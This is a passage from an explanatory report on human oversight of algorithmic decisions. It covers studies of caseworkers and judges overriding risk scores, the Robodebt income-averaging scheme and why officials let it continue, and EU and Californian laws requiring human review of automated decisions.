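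With the score available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family in their notes. The score had already summarised the past, so they may have paid more attention to what was new. That could explain the benefit, which was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding teams of the family's history.

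If the county had judged the tool by adherence, it would have concluded that the tool had failed, and it might have tried to make workers investigate every child with a high score. Grimon and Mills estimate that such a rule would have achieved little. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers did not investigate, the average harm index was later almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in the control group, but only 0.1 above it when workers could see the score. Workers who saw the score had apparently already found most of the endangered children whom the rule would have caught.

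The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the tool alone had chosen which 30% of children to investigate. Even with assumptions that favoured the tool, workers who had the score did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The tool alone would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation. Without the tool, workers were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with low scores than other children with similar scores, and with it the rates were comparable. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is not reliable.

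Workers elsewhere have also treated scores selectively. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports on transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on history and did not account for context. That was a fair description of the Colorado tool, but a caseworker could also use it to excuse a poor decision, and the transcripts alone cannot show whether an objection was a sound criticism or an excuse.

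### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The law there requires judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. Judges may not pursue any other aim at this stage, so researchers can grade their decisions.

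An algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of a new arrest and recommends jail for those who score 6, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report also contains facts the algorithm does not use, such as signs of mental illness or homelessness.

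Some judges override the algorithm because they are stricter or more lenient, not because they disagree about who is dangerous. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 80% who have the lowest scores:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

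A positive result means that the judge's overrides make decisions less accurate.

No one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released, just as a bank cannot observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid a loan. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them misbehave, a rate of 20%. The algorithm would have released 70 of those 80, of whom 10 misbehaved, and 10 others whom the judge jailed. If all of those 10 would have behaved well, the algorithm's rate is 10/80, or 12.5%. If none would have, it is 20/80, or 25%. The records are therefore not enough to tell whether the judge or the algorithm did better. Angelova and colleagues applied these extreme assumptions to real data and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

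They narrowed this range using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within a shift. Suppose that, among defendants whose scores are below some cut-off, judges who release 80% see 12% misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 14% misbehave. A straight line through these points reaches 16% at a release rate of 100%, which is an estimate of what would happen if the court released everyone below the cut-off, as the algorithm would. Repeating this for different cut-offs gives a comparison for every judge. The estimate would be wrong if the defendants whom even lenient judges jail were much more dangerous than the line implies. However, Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the line in other ways, and when they relied on the most lenient judge and placed bounds on the rest.

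The child-welfare studies have the same problem, because no investigator checks whether a child is safe if a screener screens out the report. De-Arteaga and colleagues knew whether a family received services only if the county had investigated it. Grimon and Mills avoided this by using hospital records, which cover both investigated and uninvestigated children, and by randomising access to the score. Hospital records miss harm that never leads to a hospital visit, including much neglect. They also don't show how an uninvestigated child would have fared after an investigation, so the comparison with the tool alone still required assumptions.

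### The few judges who beat the algorithm

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random ones.

The better judges overrode risk scores about as often as their colleagues, and they overrode similar scores for similar defendants. They also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

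The more accurate judges seem to differ from the less accurate ones mainly in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and a defendant's finances when setting money bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on warning signs that predict more. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

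A court could not easily give only the best judges the right to override. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants, roughly 16% of whom misbehaved. With 500 people, chance alone can move the measured misconduct rate by about three percentage points in either direction, which is more than overrides raised it on average. Angelova and colleagues corrected for this noise when they estimated the share of good judges, but they warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them.

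The two studies measured different things, so they don't show whether screeners are better than judges at overriding a score. Grimon and Mills found mainly that workers did better with a score than without one, which may be true of the bail judges too. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges improved on the algorithm. The working conditions also differed. The Colorado teams discussed a new allegation that was not part of the model's input, often for several minutes, while most bail judges worked alone from a report.

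### Judges with other aims

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing, in which the law lets judges pursue several aims. From the early 2000s, the state recommended alternatives to prison for nonviolent offenders with low scores. Defendants just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Because defendants this close to the cut-off are very similar, the recommendation probably caused the difference.

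Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion. Total imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not change, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the reform and found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This method avoids guessing how each prisoner would have behaved if free, but it measures the effect of the whole policy, not the quality of individual overrides. They did not attempt the comparison for sex offenders because most were still in prison when the data ended.

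The result was disappointing partly because judges were lenient to young defendants. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so the tool gave young people high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The reform raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by four percentage points relative to older defendants, whereas full adherence to the tool would have raised it by 15. Researchers who graded these overrides only by reoffending would count many as errors, even where the judge had predicted the risk correctly and decided that a teenager deserved another chance.

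Judges' discretion did not always make sentencing fairer. Racial disparities did not clearly change statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because judges there were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

Recommendations can also change decisions by giving judges something else to blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges risked less blame when they followed these recommendations, because they could point to the algorithm if a released defendant committed a crime. A judge may therefore accept a recommendation for protection, without believing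 that it is more accurate than their own judgment.

### Where the tools stand

Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page still describes the tool as a support for professional judgement. By 2024, Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties were using similar systems, although Oregon had dropped its tool in 2022 after concerns about its effect on Black families. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that many US states use algorithms to predict pretrial misconduct.

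In December 2026, Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* reported that Indiana had begun a three-year, $600,000 federal pilot to develop an algorithm that matches foster children with families. Such an algorithm would raise a new version of the unseen-outcomes problem, since nobody can observe how a child would have fared with a family it did not choose.

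### When an override carries information

As with the car-parts merchants, an official's override is most likely to help when it draws on information the model lacks, such as a caller's description of what happened the night before. An override can also help when the model uses the right variables but was given incorrect values for them, as long as the official can check the original records. If an agency replaced those records with a one-page summary from the same database, officials would lose this safeguard even if they could still override the score.

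The less accurate bail judges had the same reports as the better ones, so access to extra facts is not enough. Officials also need to know which facts matter, and they rarely learn this from experience. A judge never finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, and a screener may never hear again about a child whose report the county screened out.

An agency can supply some of this feedback by recording the reasons for overrides and their results, as US regulators asked banks to do in 2011, and pooling the records across officials. In the bail data, judges released about 3,300 people whom the algorithm had recommended jailing. With that many cases, a court could, for instance, compare releases that judges explained by a place in drug treatment with those they explained by a steady job, and tell every judge which group had better results. Judges also jailed roughly 3,800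 people against the algorithm's advice. To evaluate those decisions, the court would have to compare stricter and more lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did, or release some of these defendants and see what happened.

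## Robodebt: an automated decision with the reviewers removed

Child-welfare workers and bail judges could overrule a risk score because an official still decided every case. The designers of Australia's Robodebt scheme wanted most cases handled entirely online, with little or no involvement from officials. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, used annual tax records to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had been overpaid benefits. The method was often inaccurate, and the government eventually conceded that it had no legal basis. The main account of what went wrong is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes.

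### From a tax record to a debt

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to the Royal Commission, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the mismatch, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. They averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the result matched their actual pay.

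Robodebt was a plan to work through 866,857 mismatches from just three financial years, with as little staff time as possible. It operated roughly like this:

1. Human Services obtained the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office and compared it with what the person had declared while on benefits.
2. If the two differed, a letter told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not document their pay or simply agreed with the annual figure, the program divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
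4. Wherever this average was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit, the program recorded an overpayment.
5. Human Services demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

Staff carried out these steps by hand in 2015, and the online system followed in July 2016. From September, Human Services sent 20,000 notices a week, the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

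### The averaging error

By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight, so that help arrived when they needed it. Annual records do not show how much a person earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. The job then ends, and the person receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so the program calculates A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits.

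A simplified example shows how this affects the debt. A benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$50 |
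| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, and the penalty raises the bill to A$6,435. The person owes nothing.

Averaging gets the year's total income right but assigns half of it to the wrong months. The person gains nothing from the lower figure in the first half of the year, because they were not claiming benefits then. The errors therefore do not cancel out for anyone who works for part of the year and claims benefits for the rest.

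Suppose another person earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed benefits in the second half and declared no income. This person does owe A$5,850. Both people have an annual income of A$26,000, so a calculation based on that figure alone cannot distinguish them.

A correct end date from the employer would have protected the first person, because the program would have divided the A$26,000 among 13 fortnights instead of 26. But employers did not have to report a more precise period than the financial year, and even exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed every week. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

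Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. The *Summary of the report* from the Attorney-General's Department describes a 2014 internal analysis in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. That figure counts differences of any size, but it should have stopped anyone from treating an average as proof of a debt.

### Leaving the judgement to the recipient

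The arithmetic was a structured task because written rules covered all of it. Deciding whether a mismatch meant an overpayment was not a structured task. It belongs to what Simon called the intelligence phase, and it required someone to find out when the person had worked. Compliance officers used to do this, but under Robodebt the recipient had to, and anyone who failed received a debt.

Recipients were less able to do this work than the officers had been. Officers could legally require an employer to hand over pay records, but recipients had to ask, and some of their employers had gone out of business. The debts went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Human Services also left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

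Recipients could make their situation worse by cooperating. Some logged on and confirmed their employer's annual figure because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the program would then average it.

People who never saw the letter were treated the same way. In the 2015 pilots, which covered 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, a far higher share than the budget had assumed. Many recipients had stopped receiving benefits years earlier, and Human Services wrote to the last address it held. According to its own figures, by 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all.

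Human Services reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and it denied critics' claims that the other 20% were mistakes. Neither figure measured the scheme's accuracy, because a letter that led to no debt might only have been a reasonable question, and many of the debts existed only because the program had averaged someone's income. In the version that replaced the first online system in 2017, about 48% of letters led to no debt.

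### Why nobody stopped it

The Department of Human Services designed and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit law. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The next month a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that did not mention income averaging and said that no legislation was necessary and that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had changed.

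Many people raised concerns, and the Commission traced what happened to each warning.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | Human Services took averaging out of its description of the plan |
| 2015 | Most people in the pilots did not respond | Officials did not send the written results to the department's secretary, its most senior official |
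| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers and then the secretary that the process missed necessary information | The secretary did not engage with her concerns |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services did not appeal, and kept averaging |
| Mid-2017 | The consultants PwC had almost finished a report on the scheme's deficiencies | The secretary decided that PwC should not deliver it |
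| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services paid for the advice but never acted on it |

The tribunal rulings were the clearest opportunity to correct the scheme. Several tribunal members had overridden Robodebt for the same reason, much as a person overrides a model. Human Services corrected the debts of the people who had appealed, but it ignored the reasoning, which applied to everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had no way of knowing about them.

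The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017, but this outside check also failed. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process. Its secretary also made no inquiries of his own before signing a letter stating that the scheme complied with the law. The Ombudsman gave this letter substantial weight and concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the legislation. For the next two years, ministers and officials answered critics by citing the Ombudsman's report, which in effect meant citing the department's own assurance. The Ombudsman's mistake was similar to that of JPMorgan's model reviewers, who relied on tests supplied by the traders' office.

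Managers also had strong reasons not to examine the scheme closely. The government had announced savings of A$1.7 billion from the package that included Robodebt, and later budgets added more. The Commission described a culture in which officials feared delivering bad news and the departments' lawyers did not feel free to question averaging. Stopping the scheme would have meant admitting that the savings did not exist and that the debts already collected were unlawful.

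Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In one case, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling, but it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. On 24 September he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. In the other case, brought by Deanna Amato, the court made a declaration to the same effect. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages on 19 November, eight weeks after receiving the advice.

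The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either person for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who was secretary of Human Services until September 2017.

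### Refunds and settlements

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion by 2022. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and the Commission was confident that there were other such deaths.

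Recipients settled a class action in 2020, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the resulting 2022 payments at about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the recipients' lawyers had not seen, and in 2024 two recipients sought to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. Legal and administrative costs could bring the new settlement's total to A$548.5 million.

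The Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who asked for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. In September 2026, Parliament passed a law on the treatment of the payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government had already promised to exempt about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

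The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) excludes from compensation people whose debts were based entirely on income details they supplied after receiving a letter. They went through the same automated process and the same stress, but their debts did not depend on income averaging. The settlement therefore compensates people for the rule the government used, not for its automation.

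### Would human review have prevented the harm?

The Royal Commission called the removal of people from the process "a key factor in the harm it did". There is a good case for this view. Officers who investigated 20,000 files a year could not have produced false debts nearly as fast as the online system did. An officer who phoned the person in the example would also have learned within minutes that the job had ended halfway through the year.

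But putting people back into the process did not stop the false debts. The 2015 version, which staff ran by hand, had already greatly increased the use of averaging before the online system existed. In 2017, after public criticism, the minister responsible for Human Services restored a manual step before any averaging, but the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years. A debt based on averaging would have been unlawful even if a careful employee at that step had confirmed that the arithmetic was right and the recipient had not replied.

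The rule was therefore the more basic fault, and automation mostly determined how many people it harmed. The old reviews had protected people because officers collected the evidence that averaging lacked. An official who only approved the program's result, without collecting that evidence, would not have protected them. But collecting it was slow, and at 20,000 files a year officers would have needed more than 43 years to work through 866,857 mismatches. Human Services could have hired more officers, but the promised savings depended on avoiding that expense. With adequate review, Robodebt would have been a much smaller programme, and the government might never have considered it worth running.

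Parliament could have made averaging lawful, but that would not have made it fair. The person in the example would still have received a bill for A$5,850, in effect for having had a job earlier in the year. The Commission noted that such a law would have had to reduce past entitlements retrospectively and would certainly have met opposition. That is a good reason to require departments to seek Parliament's approval, because a debate would have exposed the method to people who had no stake in the savings forecast.

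### Reforms by late 2026

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out those on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. These included requiring departments to attach legal advice to proposals for Cabinet and giving officials a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman's investigations. The changes address how Robodebt got approved and survived scrutiny.

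The government has been slower to regulate automation. The Royal Commission asked it to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published rules that independent experts could examine. The Commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. By December 2026, no general framework was in force.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
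|---|---|
| Organisations must disclose automated decision-making in their privacy policies | Passed in 2024; takes effect on 10 December 2026 |
| New laws must expressly authorise a system to make administrative decisions | Drafting guidance, updated in March 2026 |
| A framework for automated decisions in federal agencies | The attorney-general has been developing it since July 2026 |
| Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill | Introduced on 7 September 2026; still before Parliament in late November |

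The privacy change outlined in HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) should make it easier to learn that an agency uses automation. The protection is modest, because a general statement in a privacy policy would not have shown a Robodebt recipient how the department calculated their debt.

The drafting guidance addresses the original problem more directly. OPC's *Automated decision making* (2026), written by the office that drafts federal legislation, tells departments to work out early whether a system will need legal authority and, if so, consult the Attorney-General's Department. The previous edition, OPC's *Automated decision making* (2025), warned that Senate committees would check whether a bill allowed the automation of discretionary decisions, such as whether someone had made reasonable efforts. But guidance on new laws does little to stop a department that believes, or pretends, that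 it does not need one, which is what Robodebt's designers told Cabinet.

The government has consulted on a broader law. The Attorney-General's Department received more than 40 submissions, according to *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reported in July that the attorney-general would lead the work. Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, had complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that nothing had changed since the Royal Commission and that new tools in aged care and disability support left staff little room to override a computer's decision.

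Chaney introduced the September bill herself. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. It would also prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, the automation of discretionary judgements. The ban on unlawful automation would add little by itself, since Robodebt was already unlawful. The ban on automating discretion might not have applied to it, because officials could have described averaging as mere arithmetic. The required risk assessments and explanations would probably have done more, if someone outside the department could have read them.

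The targeted compliance framework, another automated welfare system, penalises people on benefits who do not meet their obligations. The government began suspending some of its most severe penalties more than two years ago because of IT errors and failures to follow social security policy. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported on 20 October that these penalties would resume the following week. The employment department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving staff guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

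## Laws that require a human in the decision

Australia has yet to settle by law what a person must contribute to an automated decision, but Europe and California have tried. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions in which no person takes part. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design certain systems so that people can oversee them, and to assign people to do so. California's SB 947 requires a person to check a system's case for disciplining or dismissing an employee. In December 2026, only Article 22 was binding, and the other two requirements were due to take effect in 2027. All three rely partly on reviewers to recognise when a system is wrong, which experiments with doctors suggest they often can't do.

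### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An example is a lender's website automatically refusing someone credit.

The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A lender relying on either exception can therefore automate its refusals and involve a human only when someone objects.

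Because of the word "solely", an organization could avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on everything. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidelines, first adopted in 2017, that count a reviewer only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and they consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the company to explain, it told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the details secret and argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

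The EU Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan to applicants with a low score. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to give one, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used their data, and that giving them a complicated formula is not enough.

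The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to use a person as a mere formality in an automated decision, but courts must still decide how much reliance on a score counts as drawing on it "strongly". A high adherence rate is not enough to prove such reliance, since loan officers who read every file might still agree with an accurate score almost every time.

A better test is to change only the score in each file and see how much the decisions change. Suppose loan officers refuse 30% of a set of old applications, then review the same files with much worse scores. If they now refuse 35%, they are treating the score as one fact among several, but if they refuse 95%, the score is determining their decisions. The software fault in Allegheny County was in effect an accidental test of this kind, and a bank could run one deliberately at little cost.

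### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk AI systems between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. The Act defines high-risk systems mainly through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as scoring borrowers, selecting job applicants and assessing claims for public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

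Under Article 14, whose text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a system that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
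- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the deployer's duties. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for businesses, summarises the main staffing duty as choosing overseers with competence, training and authority. The Act also requires that overseers have the necessary support. Deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider.

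Dividing the work makes sense because the provider and the buyer control different things. A bank that buys a scoring system can't show reviewers how uncertain a score is if the provider never built that feature, and the provider can't stop the bank from giving each reviewer 300 files a day.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, a guide to the Act, calls this the regulation's strictest oversight requirement and stresses the word "separately", but also notes exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The emphasis on separate verification is justified because two checkers who each miss 30% of false matches will both miss only 9% if their mistakes are unrelated. If the second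 checker simply trusts the first, the pair will miss 30%.

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the EU published an amending law that postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For Annex I systems, the date is August 2028, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

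The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the reasons: the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise the rules and assess systems. The late standards matter particularly for Article 14, because "enable a person to oversee the system" is hard to turn into a design without a standard.

The same law weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI know enough about it, and now have to take measures to support their learning. EU legislators thought the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms. Article 26 still requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems, so the change mostly affects other employees, who are often the first to see an odd result.

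### Discipline and dismissal in California

California's SB 947 covers fewer decisions than the European laws, but it is more explicit about what the reviewer must do. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies to public and private employers. It covers systems that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that helps or replaces human judgement. The employer's duties depend on how much it relies on that output when disciplining or dismissing someone.

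| Role of the system's output | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Sole basis for the decision | Nothing makes this lawful |
| Primary basis | Have a person corroborate the decision, notify the employee in writing, and describe the employee's data on request |
| One factor among several | No duty to corroborate or notify |

In *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, a commentary on an earlier version, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips complained that nothing marked the point where "primarily" becomes "solely". The final text defines neither word. The boundary between "primarily" and "one factor" may cause more trouble, because an employer that calls the output one factor escapes the duties altogether.

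The legislature shifted the burden of proof to employers. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system's output or that it followed the rules. Both will be difficult to prove if the employer has no records of its reasoning.

To corroborate an output, the reviewer can use personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. But the reviewer can also use the data that produced the output. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

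Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker whose scanner was idle for more than ten minutes on twelve occasions. A manager opens the scanner log, counts twelve long gaps and confirms the dismissal. The log is accurate, but the conveyor belt had broken down on most of those days, which any colleague could have explained. The manager has checked the output against the data behind it, as the statute allows, and the worker has still lost a job because of a broken machine. A more diligent manager would have found the output misleading, and the employer would then have had to drop it, but the statute does not clearly require anyone to look beyond the log.

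Checking the same data catches some errors, such as a log that belongs to another worker, but it can't catch a bad rule applied to correct data, which was the fault in Robodebt.

The June 2026 version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation," according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). It also covered independent contractors and would have given workers a copy of up to twelve months of their data. The final law entitles workers to a description of the data instead of a copy. It covers only employees, which probably leaves out most drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps. Earlier drafts, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would also have let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

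The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes a manager 90 minutes at $50 an hour, skipping it saves $75, so the penalty alone deters an employer only if the chance of being caught is above 15%. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which would matter more to a large employer than the penalty does.

The employee receives the notice with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name someone to contact. Unlike the GDPR, the law does not give the employee a right to contest the decision.

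### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, while others require that officials keep their discretion or that human input be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rest on the false assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. According to the research he cites, people often defer to bad advice, override good advice and fail to tell the two apart.

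The second step of his argument is that if reviewers can't do what the policy assumes, requiring them makes a faulty algorithm politically easier to adopt without making it safe. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that official for not catching it. An ineffective review requirement may therefore be worse than none, because without it the agency would have had to defend the algorithm itself.

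In a 2025 paper on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, warned against assuming that having a person involved is enough to make a system safe.

Green proposed replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using any algorithm for a decision. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also need evidence that they could oversee the algorithm effectively. The public could then examine the justification and any such evidence, and a democratic body would have to approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

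His claim about people's abilities is too sweeping. Child-welfare workers in Colorado made good use of a risk score, and Zalando's managers made some very profitable overrides, but most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled. These mixed results strengthen the case for making each agency test its own arrangement before using it, since whether oversight works depends on the task and the reviewers. Democratic approval is harder to require of private firms, because legislatures won't vote on a retailer's scheduling software.

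### Physicians and a failing AI

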